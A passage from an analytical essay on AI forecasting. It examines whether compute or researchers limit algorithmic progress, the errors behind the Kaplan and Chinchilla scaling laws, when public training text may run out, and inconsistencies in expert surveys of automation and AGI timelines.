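OpenAI may also fail to carry out its plans. According to CNA, the company expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and is on track to use up by 2028 the money it raised in March. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count showing that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But they also cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 3.3 each year. A slowdown at OpenAI would not slow the frontier if a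 competitor kept up the old rate.

### Whether compute or researchers limit progress

In the slowdown model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more hardware. They also tried a version in which human researchers contribute two-thirds of the research input, and halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But in that version, OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 each year regardless of what AI can do, so it still leaves out AI researchers.

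Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute, using the elasticity of substitution between them. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits research effort. Suppose the two inputs matter equally and a company gets 100 times as much research labour with the same compute. Research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but doesn't quite double if it is 0.5.

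The study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies' use of each shows how readily they substituted one for the other. When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, it was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite answers about whether researchers can substitute for compute, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

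The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and set it at a third of training compute throughout. In its test of a falling γ, Whitfill's later paper with Snodin and Becker puts training at a tenth of the total, which makes research compute nine times training compute. The two papers may define these terms differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

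Even with easy substitution, runaway growth requires λ/β (defined above) to exceed 1, so that better algorithms yield new ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. The slowdown paper's estimate is 0.95, so a small error could change whether this condition is met.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, use a different method. They multiply three factors: the return to research effort, the effect of AI ability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI ability. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, and the effect of algorithms on ability at 6.5. The effect of AI ability on research effort must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's staff reported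 a fourfold speed-up after a rise of 16 points, which is about 9% a point. That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high, so by this calculation the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining.

That conclusion is fragile. If most of the fourfold gain came during the last nine points, the recent rate would already reach 15%. The return to research also depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster as well, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

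More recent evidence tentatively supports some feedback. METR concluded that faster compute growth did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This conflicts with a strictly proportional model, in which horizon growth speeds up only when compute growth does. However, a compute limit can still slow the faster growth later.

The slowdown model leaves out AI systems that do research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the opposite simplification. It models when AI labour can replace human labour in AI research, but states that it does not describe how shortages of training or experimental compute could prevent an explosion.

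Forecasters should therefore not average the dates from the two kinds of model. The *AI 2027* timelines model depends on AI speeding up research, while the slowdown forecast holds only if such feedback stays weak. If a feedback model gives 2028 for some milestone and a slowdown model gives 2034, the average is 2031, which neither model predicts. A forecaster can instead state a probability for each case, which others can then dispute. Suppose strong feedback has a 40% chance of occurring, and the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 is 90% with strong feedback and 20% without it. The overall chance is then 0.4 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 0.2, or 48%.

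### Published rates of algorithmic progress

Both kinds of model need an estimate of how fast algorithms improve, which nobody measures directly. Researchers usually estimate it by choosing a fixed result and calculating how much less compute is needed to reach it each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, halves about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that the rate of improvement depends on how much compute is available. Ho's later estimate of a tenfold improvement a year covers all of development, including training after pre-training.

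| Source | Yearly gain | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | Pre-training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.5 times at small scale, 2.5 at the frontier | Pre-training at a given scale |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | METR's time horizon, including later training |
| Ho (2026) | 10 times | All stages of development |

The figures of 3 and 6 in Google DeepMind's report fall within the same range. The estimates differ partly because of real disagreement and partly because they cover different things. For example, a method that improves a model after pre-training counts towards the tenfold figure but not towards Ho's earlier one. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval around the 3.5 figure runs from about 2 to 37 times a year, which includes every other figure here except the one for small-scale training.

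Gundlach and colleagues' result matters most if compute growth slows. They estimate that better algorithms produced a total gain of about 3,360 times at 2023 levels of compute, while Ho and colleagues' rate implies 22,000 times over the same period. At small scale the gain could be as little as 20 times. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the gain at 2023 levels. If better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, slower compute growth also reduces the benefit from algorithms already discovered.

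Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case of this dependence in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing, and might find different ones if it stopped.

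### Counting the same progress twice

Estimates of algorithmic progress are usually residuals, meaning whatever growth remains after researchers subtract the contribution of compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate theirs, in logarithmic rates, as

growth of A = (growth of horizon) / γ − growth of C

If horizons double every seven months and γ = 0.454, effective compute must have grown about 13.7-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 3.4. A researcher who believes that training compute grew only 2.3-fold would have to conclude that algorithms improved about sixfold. Both pairs of estimates fit the past horizons because each multiplies to about 13.7.

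A forecaster who multiplies the sixfold figure from one study by the fourfold figure from the other gets growth of 24 times a year. This counts a factor of 1.75 twice each year, so after five years the forecast of effective compute is about 17 times too high. Google DeepMind's report multiplies an algorithmic factor of 3 a year by 3.75 a year for hardware and spending. Replacing the 3 with the 6 avoids double counting only if the source of the 6 subtracted a similar amount of compute growth.

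Forecasters can make another version of this mistake with the slowdown model. Its ratio of horizon growth to compute growth already includes the algorithmic progress that experiments produce, so a forecaster who adds threefold yearly progress counts it twice. Someone who believes that algorithms will keep improving whatever happens to compute has to remove that progress from the ratio first. If λ/β is 0.95, halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about a quarter instead of a half, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to a little over nine.

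A backcast can expose such errors. With γ = 0.454, the mixed figure of 24-fold growth a year implies that horizons doubled every 5.8 months, but in the data behind both studies they doubled every seven months.

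## How much training data scaling forecasts assume

A forecast that training compute will keep growing also implies something about training data, because developers have to spend the compute on something. For language models, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads during training. With 100 times the compute, a developer could train a model 100 times larger on the same text, train a model of the same size on 100 times as much text, or do something in between. A scaling law predicts which split gives the lowest error. Forecasters who rely on a scaling law therefore assume, often without saying so, that a certain amount of text will be available.

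### Two laws with opposite advice

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted this equation to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters:

loss = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

Loss is the model's error in predicting the next token, S is the number of training steps, and N_c and S_c are fitted constants. The researchers combined the equation with a rule for how much text to process in each step. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data" and that most extra compute should go into larger models, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27.

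Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a different equation:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, and the other two terms are the extra error from limited model size and limited training data. For a given C, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D to C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted α and β were similar, so model size and data should grow at similar rates. This method gave an exponent of 0.46 for N. Two other methods, which looked for the best model at each level of compute, gave 0.50 and 0.49.

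The table uses 0.50 for the second law. Its last two rows apply both laws to the compute that DeepMind used for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters.

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size with 100 times the compute | 29 times | 10 times |
| Data with 100 times the compute | 3.5 times | 10 times |
| Best model size for Gopher's compute | about 800 billion parameters | 67 billion parameters |
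| Data for that model | about 0.12 trillion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |

Developers had mostly made their models larger. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG have between 175 and 530 billion parameters, but each learned from only about 300 billion tokens. To test their law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

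A group of 73 competitive forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the 2023 figure in March 2022. A forecaster who projected scores from compute alone would have missed its gain over Gopher, because both models used the same amount.

### Which choices caused the conflict

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, but Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every run. A run that stopped early never reached the low rates, so the results understated how well a model could do with short training.

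*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by reproducing Kaplan's result on two collections of web text and then correcting one choice after another. Each row of the table keeps the earlier corrections, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate. The final column is calculated from the RefinedWeb exponent.

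| Setup | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb | Data with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's choices | 0.86 | 0.84 | 2.1 times |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 | 3.9 times |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 6.3 times |
| Lower the learning rate during each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 7.2 times |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 | 10.1 times |

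The first row is well above 0.73 because it reproduces Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88. Kaplan's team lowered that figure to 0.73 by adjusting for the amount of text processed in each step.

The last layer turns a model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. Leaving this layer out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study and about 90% for the smallest. The warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more than some small models should have been trained on in total. These models had to be trained on extra text just to get past the warmup, so their data needs looked too high and the later growth in data looked too slow. Kaplan's large fixed batches of text also left small models with only a few hundred training steps.

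Lowering the learning rate during training, which Hoffmann's team had suggested as the cause, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final setup reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate. Making the corrections in a different order could change the size of each step, but not this final result.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found part of the answer independently. Kaplan's count of parameters leaves out the embedding, a table that turns tokens into numbers. From the sizes of Chinchilla's test models, they estimated

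total parameters = N + 47,491 · N^(1/3)

where N is Kaplan's count. The embedding makes up half the total when N is about 10 million, and almost none of it in very large models. Pearce and Song then used Chinchilla's law to simulate training runs for models as small as Kaplan's, and analysed them with Kaplan's count. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, although the law behind the simulated data has an exponent near 0.5. Their experiment with five tiny models gave 0.49 with total parameters and 0.74 with Kaplan's count.

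Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to the count. Porian's team finds that the warmup also mattered, which Pearce and Song didn't identify. Both reject the learning-rate schedule as the main cause.

The faults did so much damage because they affected small models most. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* by deliberately distorting Chinchilla's parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the recommended amount of data per parameter but not its trend. Adding a constant to every count, which distorts small models far more than large ones, changed the trend itself. Constants between about minus 40 million and plus 40 million moved the fitted α from 0.20 to 0.48. An error in the trend grows the further a forecast extrapolates, so a reviewer should check whether any suspected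 fault affects small and large models equally.

Schaeffer's team also found that Chinchilla's published parameter counts can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%, but all three still lead to about 20 training tokens per parameter.

### A fitting error in Chinchilla's third method

The successful law also had a fault, since the Chinchilla paper's third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two implied about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used. To investigate, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from one of the Chinchilla paper's charts, where each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. They then refitted the equation to 240 of these runs.

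| | Published fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| α, for model size | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β, for data | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for N | about 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

One warning sign was the paper's very narrow range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu estimated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

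A lead researcher on the Chinchilla paper confirmed the cause. The team's program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller value made the fitting algorithm stop too soon. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, although its source files gave 0.2849. For a typical dataset, this rounding alone gives readers a data term about 13% too large.

Readers could detect the mistake without new experiments because three methods in one paper were supposed to measure the same thing. The paper mentioned that the third method favoured smaller models but described the three sets of predictions as similar.

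### Kaplan's other exponent

A reader who looks up Kaplan's advice may find the wrong number. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research, state that Kaplan's work on dividing compute found D ∝ N^0.74. In the original paper, this exponent answers a different question, namely how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting, which means learning its training text at the expense of performance on new text. The paper gives the requirement as

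D ≥ 5,000 · N^0.74

and warns that this is usually not the most efficient use of compute. The exponents for dividing compute, 0.73 and 0.27, imply D ∝ N^0.37. For a model ten times larger, the first rule calls for 5.5 times the data and the second for 2.3 times.

The two rules conflict within Kaplan's own paper. If N grows as C^0.73, avoiding overfitting requires data to grow as C^0.54, but the compute-efficient plan supplies only C^0.27, so there would eventually be too little text even if the model never read anything twice. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this. Their compute law predicted that loss would fall as C^−0.050, while their data law allowed it to fall only as C^−0.03. They calculated that the two predictions would start to conflict at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and said that their laws must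 break down at or before that point.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" describes the point where its compute and data scaling laws contradict each other as many orders of magnitude away. Converted into operations, that point is about 8.6 × 10^23, only 1.5 times the compute used for Gopher. The paper also speculates that it might mark the best performance Transformer language models could reach.

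Chinchilla suggests a simpler explanation, that Kaplan's estimate of how fast data should grow with compute was too low. If data grows as C^0.5, Kaplan's law for data lets the loss fall as C^−0.048, almost exactly the rate that the law for compute predicts. Most of the contradiction disappears, so the contradiction was already evidence of the error in 2020.

### What 51 papers reported

Finding these errors required data and code that most scaling studies don't provide. Li's team surveyed 51 papers and counted how many reported each detail a reader would need.

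| Detail | Papers |
|---|---|
| A scaling law in numbers | 45 |
| How the models were trained | 40 |
| What the variables mean | 36 |
| How the models were evaluated | 29 |
| How the curve was fitted | 28 |
| Code for the analysis | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

The survey's totals are not entirely consistent. It reports in one place that 19 of 42 papers provide code, and it describes the 23 papers that don't describe the fitting as a little over half, which is true of 42 papers but not of 51.

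Li and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to Besiroglu's recovered data, Porian's runs and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, varying one choice at a time. When they used only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fit recommended fewer than 18 for large training runs. When they used only runs with at least 22, it recommended more than 22. The range of ratios that researchers test can therefore influence the ratio that the fit recommends.

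The fitted law also depended on the starting values, because a fitting program begins with a guess and improves it step by step. On the recovered Chinchilla data, starting from the published constants led to nearly the published law, although a wider search found a better fit. A replication that starts from the original answer can therefore seem to confirm it. Dropping all models above about 100 million parameters also changed the fitted law substantially, while the choice of error measure usually mattered less.

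When Li's team fitted Kaplan's equation for model size and data, the fits kept giving one data point as the best amount of training data. The team thinks this may be partly because Kaplan's paper left out so many details. Another possible cause is that the survey's version of the equation seems to have both fractions upside down, with N / N_c in place of N_c / N. If the team fitted that version, the loss would be lowest at an extreme, with either a tiny model or almost no text.

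The survey ends with a checklist for researchers, which also works as a list of questions for a reviewer:

- **The equation.** Which form did the researchers fit, what do its variables mean, and what does it assume?
- **The training runs.** How many models were there, how large were they, and what text did they learn from? How did the researchers count parameters and compute, and how did they choose settings such as the learning rate?
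- **The measurements.** Did the researchers use only finished models or also earlier stages of training? On what text and by what measure did they evaluate them, and did they adjust the scores?
- **The fit.** Which error measure, algorithm and starting values did they use, and did they check the law against other runs?

Li's team says that following the list can't guarantee a good fit.

### How far a scaling law reaches

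Researchers don't agree on how far beyond its data a scaling law can be trusted. Most of the surveyed papers that reported how many data points they used had fitted their law to fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 surveyed papers trained any model above 2 billion parameters.

Chinchilla is an example of an extrapolation that worked. One of the paper's three methods used training runs of up to 3 × 10^21 operations and projected to Gopher's 5.76 × 10^23, about 190 times as much compute. But the paper also projects that a model with 10 trillion parameters would take 1.3 × 10^28 operations and 216 trillion tokens. That is more than four million times the compute of the largest runs behind that method.

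Hoffmann and colleagues warned that they had only two comparable runs at large scale. They also saw the best model size start to grow more slowly at high compute, which suggests that their law overestimates the best size for future models and underestimates the data they need. Other groups have since found that model size and data should grow at roughly equal rates. Besiroglu and colleagues report that one of these groups also found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text.

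Small training runs are also little help in working out how loss relates to abilities. Porian and colleagues note that most abilities a model shows without further training don't appear at the scales they tested.

### When public text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI have published two forecasts of when language models will have used all public text, both called *Will we run out of data?* In the 2022 edition, they predicted that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In the 2024 edition, they estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They predicted that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained them on more text than is optimal for their size.

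Much of the change came from counting more text as usable. The later edition treats carefully filtered web pages as good training text, while the earlier one relied on curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The later edition also allows for training models on the same text several times. The two forecasts therefore estimate different stocks of text, and the later date doesn't mean demand for text grew more slowly than expected.

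If training compute grows fourfold a year and training data grows as the square root of training compute, the data needed for the largest models doubles every year. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the largest models would need a stock of 300 trillion tokens after 4.3 doublings, in 2028. Doubling the stock delays that date by only one year, so stock estimates from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens give dates spanning a little over three years.

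The choice of scaling law also changes the date. The next table shows how much compute a training run would use when it needs 300 trillion tokens. Dates are relative to the date for a constant 20 tokens per parameter, again assuming that compute grows fourfold each year.

| Assumption | Compute for that run | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's law | 2 × 10^36 | 13 years later |
| Chinchilla's third method, new fit | 3.9 × 10^28 | 3 months later |
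| 20 tokens per parameter | 2.7 × 10^28 | none |
| 100 tokens per parameter | 5.4 × 10^27 | 14 months earlier |
| Chinchilla's third method, published fit | 4.2 × 10^27 | 16 months earlier |
| 1,000 tokens per parameter | 5.4 × 10^26 | 34 months earlier |

Kaplan's law would have put off the data shortage for more than a decade, but only if applied far beyond the point where its creators expected it to fail. The fitting error in the Chinchilla paper shifts the date of the shortage by about 19 months, which is more than tripling the stock of data would shift it at this pace.

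The rows with 100 and 1,000 tokens per parameter describe a deliberate choice to train a smaller model on far more text than is optimal under the law. A developer who expects many users may prefer this because a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. With compute fixed, raising the number of tokens per parameter fivefold multiplies the text needed by √5, or about 2.2. The extra text affects the exhaustion date only if developers train their largest models this way.

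Training on the same text more than once makes a limited supply last longer, though the model may learn less each time. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* describes a 2023 scaling law that accounts for this by replacing the actual amounts of data and parameters with smaller "effective" ones.

If each further reading of the same data is worth 80% of the one before, four readings of 100 trillion tokens amount to about 295 trillion tokens of effective data, in the terms used by *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024). The total can't exceed 500 trillion, however many readings there are. A forecaster who starts from the 2024 edition's 300 trillion shouldn't add the gain from repetition, because that figure already accounts for it.

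Repeated data can also distort the scaling law. The AI company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 for model size on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian's team got 0.518 on the same collection, which holds only about 30 billion tokens, and suspects that DeepSeek's models trained on some of it more than once. A forecaster who used the higher exponent would underestimate how fast data needs grow with fresh text. The 2025 survey by Li's team also reports that repeated data produces different scaling patterns, and that some researchers add terms for repetition to their equations.

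Forecasts need a similar assumption about the value of synthetic text, which is written by AI models. If models learn as much from a synthetic token as from a human one, the stock of text has no fixed limit, but if they learn nothing new from synthetic text, the date when the stock runs out doesn't change. The 2024 edition names synthetic data as one way progress might continue, so its dates are for when human text runs out, not when AI stops improving.

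Forecasts of compute can conflict with forecasts of text. Suppose one forecaster expects compute to grow fourfold a year until 2032, another expects training data to grow as the square root of compute, and a third estimates the stock of text at 300 trillion tokens. Starting from Llama 3, the first two forecasts imply a need for 3,840 trillion tokens in 2032, almost 13 times the stock. At least one of these assumptions has to change, perhaps because developers put more of the compute into larger models, synthetic text or later stages of training.

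In Besiroglu's new fit, the data term B / D^β falls from about 0.075 at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to 0.011 at 300 trillion, compared with an irreducible loss of 1.82. Having unlimited text beyond that point, rather than running out, could therefore lower the loss by only about 0.6%. With the originally published constants, the remaining term is about three times as large. Both estimates extrapolate the law to more than a hundred times Chinchilla's data, and neither shows how much ability such a small difference in loss might represent.

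## Whether answers in surveys and forecasting platforms agree with one another

Many AI forecasts come from surveys and forecasting platforms, which ask people for a probability or a year and publish the combined answer. These forecasts have no fitted curve or scaling law that a reviewer could rerun with different inputs, but a reviewer can check whether the answers are consistent with one another.

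### How a bettor profits from incoherent odds

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. One of those laws is that if B implies A, B can't be more likely than A.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2043, but only a 25% chance that they will be able to work as truck drivers by then. These probabilities are incoherent, because machines that can do every occupation can drive trucks. If the forecaster trades at these odds, using tickets that pay $1 if the event happens, a bettor can sell the forecaster an every-occupation ticket for 40 cents and buy a truck-driver ticket from the forecaster for 25 cents, gaining 15 cents up front.

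| By 2043, machines can do | Bettor receives | Bettor pays out | Profit, with the first 15 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0.15 |
| Truck driving only | $1 | $0 | $1.15 |
| Every occupation | $1 | $1 | $0.15 |

The bettor makes at least 15 cents whatever happens, without knowing anything about AI. Against coherent odds, no combination of bets guarantees a profit. The test works only if one event implies the other and both bets hold under the same conditions.

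### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when the same would be true of every occupation. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

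All four surveys give a much later date for machines being able to do every occupation than for machines being able to do every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The occupation figure in the first row of the table comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The figures in the last row come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press about the newest survey.

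| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap | Wait for occupations divided by wait for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap in years has narrowed since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. It has grown in every round relative to the time researchers expect to wait.

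AI Impacts published the newest survey in September 2026, when its answers were already more than 18 months old. Portfolio reports that 10% of the invited researchers responded and that the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. Its authors still can't explain the gap.

The published dates come from curves fitted to each person's answers, but the raw answers have the same problem. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers for the 2023 survey. On average, respondents gave a 34.7% probability that machines could do every task by 2043, and a 12.3% probability that they could do every occupation by then. If $1 tickets on each outcome traded at these averages, a bettor could buy the occupation ticket, sell the task ticket, and make at least 22 cents.

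Averaging can't have caused this, because if each person gave occupations at least as high a probability as tasks, the averages would be in the same order. Grace and colleagues often gave different versions of a question to different random groups, so probably few respondents, if any, saw both questions and could notice the conflict. Random groups of this size should have similar views on AI, so the difference most likely comes from the questions.

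### Feasibility, adoption and other explanations

Both survey definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the question about occupations asks when machines "could be built" to do the work. Sarma and colleagues are therefore wrong about what the survey asked when they write that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If they were right, most of the 69 years between the two dates could be the time businesses need to adopt the technology, and the dates would not conflict. Their reading may still describe how some people answered, since Grace and colleagues suspect that respondents may have thought of adoption despite the instruction.

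The question about tasks also told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", while the question about occupations did not. The survey's abstract includes this condition when it gives the date of 2047, but the summary by Sarma and colleagues leaves it out. To test whether the condition could explain the gap, let q be the probability of no such disruption, and treat the average respondent as one forecaster. The chance of automating every occupation by 2043 must then be at least q · 34.7%. Since respondents put that chance at 12.3%, q can be at most 35%. The condition could therefore explain the whole gap only if respondents thought a major disruption to science was at least 65% likely, which seems far too high.

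The lead-in is a more likely explanation. Before they answered the question about occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Grace's team also suggests that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The occupations respondents named give this little support, because the largest groups were computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and science, with 77. AI Impacts could test the effect of the lead-in by leaving it out for a random half of respondents.

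The survey also asked about 39 specific tasks. The median forecast for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 22 years away, and the median for AI outperforming people at every task was 24. This order is coherent, but the dates are only two years apart. If abilities arrived independently, the date for every task would be much later than the date for any single one, so the forecasts imply that the hardest abilities will arrive almost together. Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as those with a Millennium Prize, had a median of 27 years, which is later than the date for every task. This isn't clearly a contradiction, because machines could outperform people at every task without solving problems that people haven't solved either.

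### Years or probabilities as answers

The format of the answer also changes the date. In 2023, half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and supplied years, while the other half did the reverse. The date by which AI had a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second, or about 2040 and 2057. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of wording within one definition at 10 to 15 years, slightly less than this 17-year gap. Grace's team doesn't know which format is more accurate and gives them equal weight, and the headline date of 2047 depends on that choice.

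Adamczewski combines the answers about tasks and occupations. By his preferred method, the chance of full automation reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He worries that if the answers stay separate, people will pick whichever result they like. He found seven articles that cited the 2023 survey's date for tasks or its date for occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, which is earlier, and one gave both.

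Adamczewski combines the conflicting answers into one date, treating them as two measurements of the same quantity. This makes sense if the questions differ only in wording, but an average can hide how divided people are. When asked about occupations, one large group of respondents thinks full automation by 2100 is almost impossible, and another thinks it is almost certain. Adamczewski recommends publishing a range of years along with the spread of opinion, and has only moderate confidence that the two questions should be combined.

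### An 80% condition behind the date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. One heading gives the experts' median date for AGI as 2050, but according to the text below it, that date applies only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance.

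To remove the condition, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8.

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them gives a date of about 2057. The unconditional median is seven years later than the conditional one because it includes the 20% chance that panelists won't agree on AGI this century.

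This calculation is approximate, because each published figure is the median answer to a separate question. Suppose three panelists give the following answers:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, unconditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Third | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' own unconditional forecasts is 30%, even though each panelist's forecasts are coherent. Calculating the exact figure requires the individual answers.

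### What the panel and Metaculus count as AGI

Under the panel's definition, AGI must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and includes no cost limit. The post doesn't explain the difference.

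The event also depends partly on the panel itself, because more than half its members must agree that AGI exists. If they are slow to recognise it, the date will be later than the technical achievement. An earlier round of the panel had a worse problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the best match. Someone certain that 30% of colleagues would choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they see no chance of "rapid" being the most popular choice. The institute had presented these answers as ordinary probabilities. It reworded its report after criticism, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and titotal explains the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that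 a majority will agree.

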